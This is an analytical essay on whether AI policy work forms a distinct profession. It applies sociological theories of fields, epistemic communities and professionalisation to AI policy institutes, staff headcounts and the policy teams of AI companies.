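# Is AI Policy a Distinct Profession? The Evidence For and Against

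## What AI policy work is and what would make it a profession

AI policy is work on the public rules, institutions and international arrangements that govern artificial intelligence (AI). People do this work in research institutes, AI companies, government departments, universities and campaign groups, and since the mid-2010s many of them have done it full time. Some call it a field, others an occupation or a profession. A field needs organisations that monitor one another, and an occupation needs paid jobs under a common name. A profession needs much more, including some control over who may do the work and how they do it.

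Three jobs show why the choice of word is hard. A researcher at an institute writes proposals on how governments should regulate AI. In *Levers of Power in the Field of AI* (Mackenzie, Punj and colleagues, 2025), one such researcher, given the name Alex, says the job is to "generate policy options with input from specialists, policymakers, and impacted people". A lobbyist at an AI company reads a draft bill, identifies the clauses that would cost the employer money or delay a product, and meets legislators' staff to ask for changes. An official at a government testing body tests a new model, for example to see how far it can help someone break into a computer network, and reports the results to ministers.

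These three people may attend the same conference and argue about the same clause. But the lobbyist owes the employer a favourable outcome, while the official owes the government an accurate measurement and needs programming and experimental design skills that the lobbyist can do without. A surgeon, a press officer and a laboratory technician in one hospital have only the subject of health in common, and nobody thinks they share an occupation. A judge, a company's in-house counsel and a criminal defence barrister have jobs at least as different and answer to different people, but everybody calls them lawyers, and they share training, a qualification and a body of doctrine. Whether AI policy is a profession depends roughly on which of these two groups its practitioners resemble.

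### Public rules and company rules

Much of the evidence on this question concerns organisational AI governance, which is a different kind of work from AI policy. People who do this work make sure that their own company or agency follows laws, standards and internal rules when it builds or uses AI. They keep inventories of AI systems, check purchases, write internal procedures and train colleagues.

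Mackenzie and colleagues' study includes both kinds of work. They sent personalised questionnaires to twelve decision makers in North America and Europe and presented the answers as portraits with invented names. Alex does AI policy, and so does Jaime, a public servant who carries out research and policy analysis for senior civil servants. Dana, an "architect in responsible AI" at a large company, does organisational AI governance, designing frameworks, running literacy programmes and defining technical requirements for the firm's own systems. Mackenzie and colleagues place all of them in one "field of AI", together with a senator, a data-science executive and a rabbi, because they use "field" for everything that organisations and individuals do about a given topic. That definition suits their question of how individuals influence institutions, but it does not help much with the question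 of occupations. Neither does a sample of twelve people whom the researchers chose for their power.

Work is AI policy if the rules it deals with will bind everyone, and organisational AI governance if they will bind only the employer, whoever the employer is. A company lobbyist does AI policy because the job is to influence public rules. An official who checks that a tax agency's own software meets the agency's standards does organisational AI governance, even though the state pays the salary. Some people do both, such as company staff who write an internal safety procedure and then urge legislators to copy it into law. In such cases it seems best to count each task separately.

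Treating organisational governance and public policy work as the same thing overstates the evidence that AI policy is a profession. Organisational governance has a large market, since any firm that uses AI may need somebody to do it, and it can copy the model of the privacy profession. A count of companies hiring "AI governance" staff therefore mostly measures demand for compliance work. A certificate in that work shows that its holder can apply a standard inside a firm, but it is little evidence that they could draft a treaty or judge a bill.

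### Occupation, field and epistemic community

An occupation is paid work that employers and workers recognise by name and that people can do full time, such as funeral directing. Reviewing articles for scientific journals takes skill and many people do it, but it isn't an occupation because reviewers fit it around another job, mostly without pay, and hardly any would call it their line of work.

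A field is a set of organisations and people who take account of one another and compete or cooperate over the same stakes. According to *Toward a General Theory of Strategic Action Fields* (Fligstein and McAdam, 2011), members roughly agree on what is at stake, know who holds power, and know which tactics the others will accept as legitimate. Each still interprets the others' moves from its own position, so a field can be full of conflict. A group of US colleges that compare themselves with one another and compete on that basis is a field, but the country's 2,500 or so four-year colleges and universities ordinarily do not form one together. The boundary can move with the issue. Fligstein and McAdam suggest that if Congress took up a bill that threatened the tax status of all higher education, the 2,500 would become a single field for as long as the fight lasted.

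They also describe emerging fields, in which two or more actors already act with each other in mind but have not yet agreed on the rules. Their example is the American car industry between 1890 and 1920. New fields tend to appear close to old ones and draw people and organisations from them. A major new law can make room for a new field. Members of a field need not share training or goodwill. A lobbyist and an institute researcher who wants the lobbyist's employer regulated can belong to the same field because they are opponents. Evidence that AI policy is a field is therefore fairly easy to find, but it does not show that AI policy is an occupation.

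The third term, epistemic community, comes from the study of international relations and means a network of experts who advise decision makers. The political scientist Haas (1992), in *Introduction*, the opening article of a journal issue on such networks, lists four things that members share. They have principled beliefs that give them a reason to act, and causal beliefs about how the problem arises and what a given policy would do about it. They also agree on how to weigh and validate knowledge in their field, and they have a common policy enterprise, a set of practices that they direct at the problem because they believe this will improve human welfare. The scientists who used their knowledge of the atmosphere to press for protection of the ozone layer meet this definition. Haas calls economists as a whole a profession instead, because they share methods and ways of explaining things but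 not values. A subgroup of economists with its own programme, such as the Keynesians, might qualify as an epistemic community.

Haas argues that if new findings undermined the causal beliefs behind their advice, members of an epistemic community would withdraw from the debate, while an interest group would carry on. In the case of whaling, this test separates the biologists who studied whales from both the managers of the whaling industry and the environmentalists who lobbied against them. The test is demanding and hard to apply, because few policy disputes produce a clean refutation. The definition also leaves unclear how much agreement a community needs. Adler (1992), in *The emergence of cooperation*, treated the American experts who developed the idea of nuclear arms control as an epistemic community, but described them as several factions held together by common rivals. Cross (2013),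 in *Re-thinking Epistemic Communities Twenty Years Later*, found that the concept had hardly developed since Haas's volume and that most research had applied it only to groups of scientists. Writers now apply the term to the AI safety community, and both points call for some care in doing so.

Haas distinguishes professions from epistemic communities partly by where their members get their ethical standards. Members of a profession take them from a professional code, while members of an epistemic community take them from their principled approach to the issue itself and look for work that fits it. If a survey found that people in AI policy share a strong sense of mission, that would support the claim that they form an epistemic community, but not that they form a profession, which has to unite people who disagree about the mission.

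### How an occupation becomes a profession

A profession is an occupation with its own expert knowledge, controlled entry, common standards of conduct and a recognised claim to certain tasks. Medicine has all of these, whereas advertising is an occupation that lacks most of them.

The classic account of how an occupation becomes a profession is *The Professionalization of Everyone?* by the American sociologist Wilensky (1964). In the 1950s some sociologists thought that nearly all work was turning professional; *A Re-examination of the Hypothesis of Physician Deprofessionalization* reports a 1953 claim that even blue-collar workers were becoming professionals. Wilensky replied that writers were using the label for any job with specialised skills, a certificate or secure tenure. He studied the histories of eighteen occupations and found a typical sequence. People begin to do the work full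 time. A training school opens, and the teaching eventually moves into universities. Teachers and graduates found an association, which campaigns for legal protection, usually a licence. A formal code of ethics tends to come towards the end.

Wilensky then sorted occupations by how far they had become professions, in a passage reprinted in the blog post *Notes on Professionalism* (2014). Law, the clergy, university teaching and to some extent medicine were solidly established by the late Middle Ages. Dentistry, architecture and civil engineering were established by the early 1900s, and certified public accounting came later. He regarded social work as still becoming a profession, along with perhaps city planning and some managerial jobs in nonprofit organisations, such as foundation executives. School teaching, nursing, librarianship and pharmacy were borderline. At the bottom he put occupations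 whose claims to professional status "are honored by no one but themselves", and he was inclined to include public relations and advertising because their market orientation overwhelms everything else. The list is sixty years old and several occupations have moved since, but it shows that he graded occupations on a scale and placed commercial persuasion low on it regardless of what its associations did.

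The order of the steps is informative too. When newer occupations departed from the usual sequence, Wilensky attributed this to the struggles for power and status found in every occupation. If an association or certificate appears before anyone has worked out what practitioners should know, it is much stronger evidence of ambition than of a profession.

Wilensky thought that expertise exercised with autonomy and an ideal of service mattered more than the steps. In a short retrospective commentary, *This Week's Citation Classic*, Wilensky (1980) called his account of what kind of expertise qualifies the most original theme of the article, and was surprised that other scholars had cited different parts far more often. If knowledge is too general and vague, laymen already know it and see no reason to defer to a specialist. Knowledge that is too narrow and specific is easy to program, so an employer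 can turn it into a routine. An occupation that claims exclusive control needs knowledge between the two, partly explicit, which people learn from books and demonstrations, and partly tacit, which they pick up by working under supervision. He expected very few occupations to meet this standard. Most would end up as mixtures, with associations that were neither trade unions nor professional bodies.

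The sociologist Andrew Abbott objected that a sequence like this follows each occupation separately, although occupations compete with one another. They compete for jurisdiction, the recognised claim to be the one that handles a given kind of problem. Abbott argued that one group can usually gain a jurisdiction only at the expense of another, or by agreement with it. According to a scholarly review of his 1988 book, *The system of professions*, these contests begin when social or technical change weakens an existing claim or creates a new kind of problem, as the spread of computers did. One group may then take over another's work, as psychotherapists took over personal troubles from the clergy, or the rivals may negotiate a division, as lawyers and accountants have. An occupation can press its claim in law, before the public or in the workplace, and can succeed in one while failing in another.

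Abbott's criterion for a profession follows from this contest. According to the same review, an occupation qualifies if and only if it can abstract its knowledge, so that its members can solve problems they have not met before. Licences and codes are not part of the definition, but are tools an occupation may or may not need to compete. Abbott and Wilensky therefore disagree about whether some actual occupations are professions.

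### Policy analysts and think-tank staff

Policy analysis is the established field closest to AI policy. Analysts compare the likely costs and effects of public measures for a minister, a legislature or a client. Universities award master's degrees in the subject, and the United States has had an Association for Public Policy Analysis and Management since 1979. Governments and consultancies advertise for "policy analysts", and people spend whole careers in the field. The British civil service calls its policy officials a profession, although nobody needs a licence to advise a minister on policy.

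On Wilensky's account, policy analysis has stopped partway to becoming a profession. It has full-time jobs, university teaching and associations, but it lacks legal protection. Its knowledge also leans towards the vague end of his range, since much of it is economics and statistics that other people know, applied to questions on which the general public also has opinions. Something like "in process" or "borderline" would be a fair classification. Policy analysis does better on Abbott's account. Cost-benefit analysis has the kind of abstraction he asks for, since it can be applied to both dams and vaccines without much trouble, and the missing licence does not count against it. Its claim to jurisdiction is weak, however, because economists, lawyers and subject specialists all advise the same ministers. Policy analysts are certainly not an epistemic community by Haas's definition, because those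 who work for rival parties share techniques but differ over values. They are not obviously one field either, since an analyst in a finance ministry and another in a city housing department on the other side of the world have no reason to take account of each other.

Staff at think tanks, the institutes that produce policy research for politicians and the press, are almost the opposite case. Thomas Medvetz, a sociologist who has studied American think tanks, places them "at the crossroads of the academic, political, bureaucratic, media, and economic fields" in his book *Think Tanks in America*, as quoted in Columbia Journalism Review's *Received wisdom*. His earlier paper, *Hybrid intellectuals*, draws on archives, interviews and a database of policy experts' education and careers. The experts described their role in four competing ways, as that of a scholar, a policymaker, an entrepreneur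 or a journalist, and Medvetz concluded that think tanks make up an emergent "proto-field". In *Think Tanks as an Emergent Field*, he calls the concept of a think tank "fuzzy, mutable, and contentious".

By the time of the book he saw more structure. On Think Tanks' *Book Review* (2014) quotes his passage saying that think tanks had developed their own conventions, norms and hierarchies, which rested on a common need for political recognition, funding and media attention. This is close to what Fligstein and McAdam mean by a field, but far from what Wilensky means by a profession. Think-tank staff work full time and have a recognisable job, but they need no particular training, and no body of colleagues decides who may do the work. Their claim to a jurisdiction is also weak, because professors, lobbyists and officials offer the same advice. Think tanks of the left and the right disagree about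 both causes and values, so their staff as a whole cannot form what Haas calls an epistemic community, though a network that runs through several think tanks could.

Medvetz also questions think tanks' independence. University scholars depend on outside money too, but they belong to a community with collective standards, and peer review gives them some protection from funders. In an interview, On Think Tanks' *The Think Tank Scholar*, he said that the filter in think tanks is weaker and works differently. Medvetz (2012), his summary of the book, goes further. It argues that staff constantly trade off the pursuit of truth against what funders, politicians and reporters want, and that doing the job well means putting rigorous, independent thinking second to changing political and economic priorities. The milder claim, that no strong body of peers protects experts from funders, seems well supported.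 Establishing the stronger one would require comparing what these people write with what they would have written under other employers, which is difficult.

Policy analysis, then, looks closer to a profession, while think-tank work looks closer to a field. A claim that AI policy is or is not a profession is incomplete unless it specifies which account of what a profession is it relies on.

### The tests

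The definitions and the two comparison cases yield seven tests. The tests draw on more than one account of a profession, so that whether AI policy passes does not depend on the choice of a single author.

| Test | What would count for | What would count against |
|---|---|---|
| Full-time work under a known name | Different employers advertise the same kind of post under similar titles, and people do it all week | The work is a slice of the jobs of lawyers, engineers or diplomats, under titles that vary from one employer to the next |
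| Own knowledge | Practitioners solve new problems with concepts and methods that neighbouring occupations lack and that take supervised practice to learn | A capable lawyer or economist picks it up in a few weeks, or an employer can reduce it to a checklist |
| A regular way in | Most entrants come through a recognisable training or junior post, and employers of different kinds accept it | People arrive from anywhere, and each employer looks for something different |
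| Careers within the occupation | People move between institutes, companies and government, rise in rank, and stay in AI policy | People pass through for a few years and return to law, diplomacy or engineering |
| Credentials and associations | Employers ask for the credential, and an association sets standards and can expel members | Nobody asks for it, anyone who pays can join, or the credential covers organisational AI governance |
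| A recognised claim to tasks | Laws, employers or the public turn to these people first for certain tasks | Other occupations do the same tasks on equal terms |
| Independence of judgement | Common standards protect a person who gives an employer or funder an unwelcome answer | Conclusions follow the interests of whoever pays |

An association counts as organisation, but it need not count as independence, because trade associations and accrediting bodies, on Fligstein and McAdam's account, mostly protect the interests of the strongest members of a field. Being employed by a company or a ministry does not in itself rule out independence. If it did, most engineers would fail the test too. Wilensky's data on 490 professors, lawyers and engineers suggested that bureaucracy may harm the ideal of service more than it harms autonomy, and that an orientation towards clients undermines colleagues'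 control over one another. On that evidence, the test of independence should be whether practitioners answer to their peers at all, whoever employs them.

Evidence about careers has to cover several years. Jaime, a civil servant in Mackenzie and colleagues' study, had long experience of government but only a few months in the AI post. Someone in that position might stay in AI policy for decades or move to transport next spring, and a headcount taken this year would be the same either way.

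The seven tests also apply to different claims. Full-time work under a known name makes an occupation, and a regular way in and lasting careers show how settled it is. A profession must also do well on knowledge, its claim to tasks and independence, and have some common standard of conduct. Something could fail all seven tests and still be a field, since a field needs only actors who take account of one another. The lack of a licence, which sceptics tend to mention first, deserves less weight than it usually gets, because policy analysts have never had one and have still had degrees, associations and whole careers.

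## Research organisations devoted to AI policy

The first organisations that worked only on AI policy were small groups inside universities. Between 2017 and 2019, foundations began to fund institutes with directors, budgets and full-time staff. These institutes had different purposes from the start and recruited from different places, which bears on whether their staff share an occupation.

### Where the institutes came from

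The Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI) grew out of university research on international politics. GovAI says it succeeded a Yale group dating from 2016 and an Oxford programme dating from 2017. Allan Dafoe, then an associate professor at Oxford, founded it in 2018 inside the university's Future of Humanity Institute, and it published a research agenda for the new subject that year. In 2021 GovAI left Oxford and became an independent non-profit. The separation seems to have taken several years, because GovAI's *Annual Report 2025* (2026) describes 2025 as the organisation's first full year of independence and reports that it completed its first audit.

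GovAI aims to help governments and companies make decisions about advanced AI, and also trains people to work for them. It ended 2025 with 40 full-time staff, including visitors on one-year posts, up from about 30 a year earlier. It spent $11.9 million that year, nearly twice as much as in 2024. Most of its named funders are philanthropic organisations, including Coefficient Giving, called Open Philanthropy until late 2025. In April 2025 GovAI moved its main office from Oxford to central London, partly to be nearer the people it advises, and it is setting up an office in Washington.

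The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) began with far more money and with people from government. In January 2019 Open Philanthropy recommended a grant of $55 million over five years to Georgetown University in Washington to launch it. Open Philanthropy's *Georgetown University — Center for Security and Emerging Technology* explains that the funder thought national security officials paid too much attention to technological superiority and too little to accidents, and wanted them to have better advice. The first director, Jason Matheny, had run the US intelligence agencies' research organisation. Other founding staff had worked at the Central Intelligence Agency, the Pentagon and the Department of Homeland Security, and one had been chief judge of a military appeals court.

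Open Philanthropy also worried that the risks of advanced AI were so speculative that useful advice might not yet be possible, and that drawing officials' attention to AI might lead to harmful early regulation. It said it would reconsider its support if Matheny left. It nevertheless added $8 million in January 2021. Good Ventures' *Center for Security and Emerging Technology — General Support (August 2021)* records another $38.92 million that August. The three grants total about $102 million.

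CSET's *Our Team* page listed 49 resident staff and seven non-resident fellows or affiliates in July 2026. In CSET's *2025 Annual Report* (2026), its director, Helen Toner, writes that CSET quickly became the largest research organisation in the world working on AI policy. That is plausible, but not everyone at CSET works on AI policy. It also has teams on biotechnology and Chinese technology transfer, and some of its analysts work on space.

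The AI Now Institute was concerned with civil rights and labour. It grew out of a series of symposia that began in 2016, and New York University celebrated its launch in November 2017. Its founders, Kate Crawford and Meredith Whittaker, worked at Microsoft and Google respectively. According to NYU Tandon's *New Artificial Intelligence Research Institute Launches*, they planned to study how AI affects people in areas such as health care and criminal justice, with six of the university's schools as partners. The Ford Foundation's *New York University* records an early grant of $250,000, far less than CSET's, approved in October 2017 for a single post to guide research on AI and civil rights.

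The AI Now Institute has operated independently since mid-2022. It takes no money from companies because it aims to hold the technology industry to account, and it describes its work as "diagnosis and policy research". In November 2026 its website listed 21 people. Twelve were fellows, advisers or people in residence, including a journalist, so the permanent staff may be as small as nine.

The Nuffield Foundation, a British charitable trust that funds social research, announced the Ada Lovelace Institute in March 2018 and committed £5 million to it over five years. The foundation had spent six months assembling partners, including the Royal Society, the Alan Turing Institute and techUK, the trade association for technology companies. The institute was to speak for the public interest, build evidence on how data and AI affect different groups, and involve the public in working out answers.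 It calls itself a "non-academic research institute" in *Our funders*.

More specialised organisations have joined these four. The Institute for Law & AI (LawAI) does legal research, advises governments and companies, and runs fellowships and events. According to LawAI's *2025 Annual Report* (2026), its full-time core staff grew from 20 to 28 during 2025, and it expected to grow by half in 2026. Most organisations founded since 2022 are smaller. SaferAI, founded in 2023, had about 14 full-time staff in 2025, and the AI Futures Project, founded in 2024, had about five.

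General think tanks also work on AI policy. GovAI reports that some of its alumni have gone to RAND, a large American research organisation that has advised the US government since the 1940s. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a defence and foreign policy think tank in Washington, covers AI within its programme on technology and national security. CNAS (2026) announced in February that Nathaniel Fick was joining that programme as a distinguished senior fellow. Fick was chief executive of CNAS from 2009 to 2012 and the first US ambassador for cyberspace and digital policy from 2022 to 2025, a job that covered AI among other subjects. People like Fick work on AI policy part of the time and would probably describe themselves as specialists in security or diplomacy.

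### The jobs inside an institute

Fewer than half of CSET's resident staff are policy analysts in the ordinary sense. By job title, 23 of the 49 are analysts, fellows or other subject specialists, including the director of analysis. Another 12 are data scientists, software engineers or survey researchers. Six handle communications and outside relations, and six more handle finance, personnel and coordination. The remaining two are the executive director and a manager of translation.

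Translation matters at CSET because much of its research depends on Chinese documents. In 2025 one team reviewed nearly 3,000 AI-related defence contract awards to identify which Chinese firms supply the country's military. GovAI's researchers use varied methods. Amelia Michael estimated what a 100-megawatt data centre would cost to build and run in the United States and in the United Arab Emirates, and found the totals similar. Luca Righetti worked out what AI companies' tests of their models' biological capabilities imply about terrorism. In his model, if AI gave enough science graduates the ability to make and use a dangerous pathogen, the yearly chance that a lone attacker causes an epidemic might rise from 0.15% to 1%. Michael's project costing and Righetti's risk analysis both count as AI policy research because of the decisions they are meant to inform.

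Other staff take the findings to officials. Matt Davies leads the Ada Lovelace Institute's "influencing and engagement strategy" on British AI policy, according to the AI Now Institute's contributor profile *Matt Davies*, and previously worked at the Open Data Institute and for the Labour Party. The job, like a company lobbyist's, involves knowing whom to talk to and when a decision is still open. Smaller organisations may need one person to do several of these jobs. The Ada Lovelace Institute's job description *Public Services Research Lead* (2025) covers developing strategy, leading research and shaping policy through recommendations, communications and networks.

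Technical advisers check whether a proposal makes sense given how AI systems work. AI Now has a chief AI scientist, Heidy Khlaaf, and a senior research scientist, who make up a large share of its small staff. Programme and research managers run fellowships, supervise projects and keep them on schedule. GovAI had four people on its talent team alone by the end of 2025. Communications staff edit and publicise the work, and may have some say in how researchers present it. For example, a public participation researcher at the Ada Lovelace Institute (2025) works with the communications team to make sure publications represent members of the public fairly.

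GovAI says the field urgently needs more people for these supporting jobs. For 2026 it planned a new track in its summer fellowship for people with experience of communications, events, fundraising or operations in other fields. They would learn about AI governance during the three-month fellowship. This suggests that GovAI considers their existing skills scarcer than knowledge of the subject, which it thinks they can learn fairly quickly. A fundraiser who makes that move changes employer and topic but does much the same work. The case for a separate occupation therefore has to rest mainly on the researchers and policy engagement staff, who are only some of the people at any institute.

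### How many people there are

The best-known headcount is Stephen McAleese's *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025*, posted in September 2025 on forums for people who work on AI safety. McAleese divides the field into technical research and "non-technical" work, which covers policy, governance and advocacy. In 2022 he estimated that there were about 100 full-time equivalents (FTEs) in non-technical work and about 300 in technical research. His estimates for 2025 were about 500 and 600. The table behind the non-technical figure lists 45 organisations with 489 FTEs in total, although he later revised the text to 49 organisations and 500 FTEs. He also found that the number of researchers with the tag "AI governance" on their Google Scholar profiles had risen from 45 to over 300.

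To find the organisations McAleese used Google and Gemini Deep Research, an automated search tool, and then visited their websites. He looked at each one's team page, LinkedIn and publications, guessed in many cases what share of the staff worked on AI safety, and settled on what he calls an "intuitive guess". Readers who commented on the post raised three main objections:

- Many people do the same work in universities and companies without calling it AI safety, and a search for AI safety organisations will miss them. One commenter pointed to Chinese research institutes in particular.
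- Broad institutes count for too much. McAleese gave the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence at Cambridge 25 FTEs, but a researcher there thought that perhaps a quarter of its work concerned the governance of very advanced AI.
- The treatment of companies is uneven. OpenAI and Google DeepMind have ten FTEs each in the non-technical table, while Anthropic does not appear in it at all.

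The second objection is weaker if the aim is to count work on AI policy, since research on the use of algorithms in welfare offices, for example, is AI policy whether or not it concerns advanced AI. The first objection is stronger, because the table omits LawAI, RAND and CNAS. The rows also count staff differently. GovAI's 40 FTEs match its entire full-time staff at the end of 2025, including operations, whereas CSET's 20 are well under half of its current resident staff and close to its number of analysts.

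The total also depends on which employers it includes. The following figures come from removing one kind of organisation after another from McAleese's table.

| What the total includes | Organisations | FTEs |
|---|---|---|
| Everything in the table | 45 | 489 |
| No government bodies (the UK AI Security Institute, the European AI Office and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation) and no AI companies | 40 | 384 |
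| Also no organisations that McAleese classes as advocacy | 31 | 305 |
| Also no Open Philanthropy, which is mainly a funder | 30 | 290 |

Leaving out governments and companies removes just over a fifth of the FTEs, and counting only research organisations in a narrow sense removes two fifths of the total. Two Chinese bodies with a combined 15 FTEs are hard to classify, and treating them as arms of the state would lower each of the last three totals further. Including LawAI's 28 staff and everyone resident at CSET would add 57. An estimate of 300 to 400 people in dedicated research organisations in late 2025 seems reasonable, but changing which organisations or staff are counted could give a figure outside that range.

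The growth rate is even less certain. A rise from 100 to 500 in three years would mean growth of about 70% a year, but McAleese's revised post puts it at roughly 30%, which would only slightly more than double the number. The figures differ because the 2022 estimate and the 2025 series use different methods. The discussion of his 2022 post, *Estimating the Current and Future Number of AI Safety Researchers*, settled on five people as a conservative estimate for the Leverhulme Centre. The newer table lists 25, and the difference is probably due more to a looser counting rule than to hiring.

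In the 2025 series McAleese also assumes that every organisation has always been its present size. On that assumption, the organisations founded by the end of 2022 already had 294 FTEs that year, almost three times his original estimate, and the total has since grown by two thirds. This understates the growth, because organisations such as GovAI have plainly expanded, while the fivefold rise probably overstates it. The true figure is likely somewhere between, and even growth of two thirds would be fast for three years.

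Many new institutes and campaign groups have appeared, but nearly half of the jobs at organisations founded after 2022 are in government. The table shows that these organisations have 195 FTEs, of which 85 are in the three government bodies. The other 17 organisations average between six and seven FTEs each.

The rise in Google Scholar tags is good evidence that the name has caught on among academics, but weak evidence about employment. Researchers choose their own tags, and a professor of law can add "AI governance" without changing jobs.

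McAleese's count stops in September 2025. GovAI was due to add six people in January 2026 and planned to expand its research team by between a quarter and a half over the year. LawAI would have about 42 staff by the end of 2026 if it met its target. These plans may not have been carried out, and the two organisations may be growing faster than the rest.

### Signs of a field and of an occupation

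The institutes take account of one another, and people move between them. Toner advised on AI policy at Open Philanthropy, was a research affiliate of GovAI while studying the Chinese AI industry in Beijing, and joined CSET at its founding. She now runs CSET and sits on GovAI's board with a Cambridge professor and a researcher from Oxford's AI governance initiative. GovAI's alumni have moved to CSET, LawAI and elsewhere. There are also links between the institutes that worry most about catastrophic risks and those that worry most about corporate power. Boxi Wu, a fellow at AI Now, co-wrote a GovAI paper on how countries might share the benefits of AI.

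These organisations also work on the same decisions. Markus Anderljung of GovAI was one of the vice-chairs when the European Union drew up its code of practice for general-purpose AI models. According to LawAI's *Annual Report 2025*, its director, Christoph Winter, advised the European AI Office on legal questions about the same code. The organisations' disagreements are also consistent with their belonging to one field, since a field can include opponents. GovAI advises AI companies on their safety procedures, while AI Now wants to reduce the power of the largest technology firms.

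It is less clear how far this field extends. Board seats and job moves connect GovAI, CSET and LawAI closely, and the first two have shared a main funder. The Ada Lovelace Institute and AI Now have other funders and weaker ties to the first group. The two groups may be better described as neighbouring fields that merge when a major law is being negotiated, like the colleges in Fligstein and McAdam's example.

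The evidence for an occupation is weaker, mainly because the institutes still depend on older disciplines for people and standards. LawAI's researchers publish in law reviews and are writing a legal commentary on EU rules, so other lawyers judge the quality of their work. GovAI's executive director has a doctorate in international relations, and its director of talent has one in politics. *Research Assistant* (2026), a job advert from the Ada Lovelace Institute, describes a team of "social scientists, legal, technical and policy experts" rather than AI policy specialists. The institute was also willing to fill its two-year post of public services research lead by secondment, borrowing someone whose career is elsewhere.

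CSET made two senior appointments in 2025 that give conflicting evidence on whether AI policy is a distinct profession. Toner, who became interim executive director in September, had spent years in AI policy. Cara LaPointe became director of analysis that autumn. HSToday's *Cara LaPointe Takes on Director of Analysis Role* reports that she had most recently led strategic assessment for the US Department of the Navy, and before that co-directed an institute at Johns Hopkins University that worked on making autonomous systems reliable. By 2025 an institute could find a leader within AI policy, but it could apparently recruit one from defence just as easily.

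AI policy could still be a distinct profession even though it borrows from older disciplines, since new occupations have to recruit their first members from somewhere and most of these institutes are less than ten years old. Their staff work full time, some are promoted from visiting posts to permanent ones, and several employers want researchers who can write about AI for officials. But the same could be said of think-tank staff who work on energy or health, and they are usually considered policy analysts who specialise in a subject. CNAS can add AI to an existing programme, and RAND can hire GovAI's alumni, without creating a new kind of job. Judging by the research organisations alone, AI policy looks like a small, fast-growing field whose members mostly practise existing occupations.

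## Policy teams inside AI companies

AI companies also employ people full time on policy, and at least one of their teams has grown faster than GovAI or LawAI. But these companies use the word "policy" for at least four jobs, which need different skills and only partly concern public rules. This makes the teams weaker evidence for a new profession than they might seem, although a company probably wouldn't pay for so many specialists if its lawyers and engineers could do the same work.

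### Four jobs under one name

Policy researchers in a company write papers and collect data much as researchers at an institute do, but they can use information that outsiders lack. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has a team that studies how people use them. Nearly 81,000 Claude users took part in an interview study listed in Anthropic's *Societal Impacts*. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, has a small research team called Strategic Futures. Its head, Dean Ball, wrote in Hyperdimensional's *That Untravell'd World* that the team reports to the chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon.

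Government affairs staff represent their employer to legislators and officials by attending meetings, commenting on bills and sometimes writing them. Anthropic has offered members of Congress a confidential draft law on AI safety, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026). Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, the chief global affairs officer, leads this work at Anthropic. He reports to the company's president, Daniela Amodei, according to Dastin's *Anthropic names global affairs chief to tackle AI policy* (2026).

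Other staff write and enforce usage rules, which set out what customers may do with a company's models. This work resembles content moderation at a social network. Anthropic has prohibitions that apply to everyone, extra requirements for uses that could seriously affect individuals, and guidelines for particular products such as consumer chatbots and services for minors. A Safeguards Team, separate from the lobbyists, builds the systems that detect violations. Anthropic's *System Trust and Reporting* (2026) reports 11.4 million banned accounts for the first half of 2026, which probably includes bans for breaking the company's other terms, such as its limits on the countries where people may use Claude.

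Finally, some people advise a company's leaders on whether they are ready to build or release a model. Miles Brundage did this at OpenAI in 2024 as Senior Advisor for AGI Readiness. OpenAI defines AGI, or artificial general intelligence, as a highly autonomous system that outperforms people at most economically valuable work. In *Why I'm Leaving OpenAI and What I'm Doing Next*, Brundage writes that he advised the company's executives and board. Such advice is mostly confidential, but some of the work behind a release appears in system cards, where companies describe a model's tests and known risks.

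Government affairs and most of the research count as AI policy because they deal with public rules. Work on usage rules is closer to organisational AI governance, because those rules bind only one company's customers. Advice on release has elements of both, since it concerns one company's decisions but may later become the model for a law. A count of a company's policy staff, or of its staff in a capital city, can easily combine all of these. Anthropic planned in September 2025 to double its Washington workforce, and Axios' *Inside Anthropic's D.C. blitz* (2025) lists policy, product work, and trust and safety among the jobs.

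### OpenAI

In OpenAI's early years, policy researchers worked closely with the people who built the models. Jack Clark, the policy director, had been a technical journalist, according to ITU's *Commissioner — Jack Clark*. Brundage, who had a doctorate in the social dimensions of science and technology and had been a postdoctoral researcher at Oxford, joined the team as a research scientist in 2018. In February 2019 the two men published a paper on the policy implications of GPT-2, an early language model. Obsolete's *End of an Era* lists their co-authors, who included Alec Radford and Jeffrey Wu, the lead authors on the model's technical paper, and Dario and Daniela Amodei, who later left with Clark to start Anthropic.

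Brundage became head of a separate Policy Research team and then of its successor, AGI Readiness. He credits these teams with starting OpenAI's external red teaming programme, in which outsiders probe a model for dangerous or unwanted behaviour, and with driving its first several system cards. The teams also published on AI agents, on regulating the most advanced models, and on using computing hardware to govern AI. Meyer (2024), in *OpenAI suffers departure of yet another AI safety expert*, writes that Brundage's job narrowed over the years. It once included safety testing methods and current questions of national and international governance, but by the end he worked only on preparing for AGI.

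When Brundage left in October 2024, OpenAI closed the AGI Readiness team. The team's economic researchers moved under OpenAI's new chief economist, Ronnie Chatterji. The rest of the team joined various other teams, and Brundage arranged to pass some projects to a new Mission Alignment group.

Brundage gave several reasons for leaving and found it hard to say which mattered most. He lacked time for research he thought important. OpenAI had also become so prominent, and its publications so closely examined, that he could not easily write about everything he wanted to. He wanted to be less biased, and thought people were right to question policy ideas from an industry with money at stake. He had already told the executives and the board much of what he thought OpenAI needed to do, and believed he could do more from outside to prepare the rest of the world. He thought neither OpenAI nor any other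 leading AI company was ready for AGI.

Journalists suspected other motives. Meyer suggested that losing the economists may have finally prompted Brundage to leave, after he had already lost some near-term policy research to newer and more senior colleagues. Obsolete connected the timing of his departure with reports that OpenAI planned to restructure as a for-profit company. Brundage gave neither explanation. He thought some limits on publication were reasonable and had helped write several versions of OpenAI's. But his account may be diplomatic, since OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had commented on a draft of it and the company had offered to support Brundage's next project.

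When Brundage left OpenAI, he planned to continue working on AI policy through research and advocacy at a non-profit, and he expected to work on it for the rest of his career. He also thought that policy research was more likely than safety or security work to be better done outside a company. For him, at least, AI policy was work he could take from a company to a non-profit.

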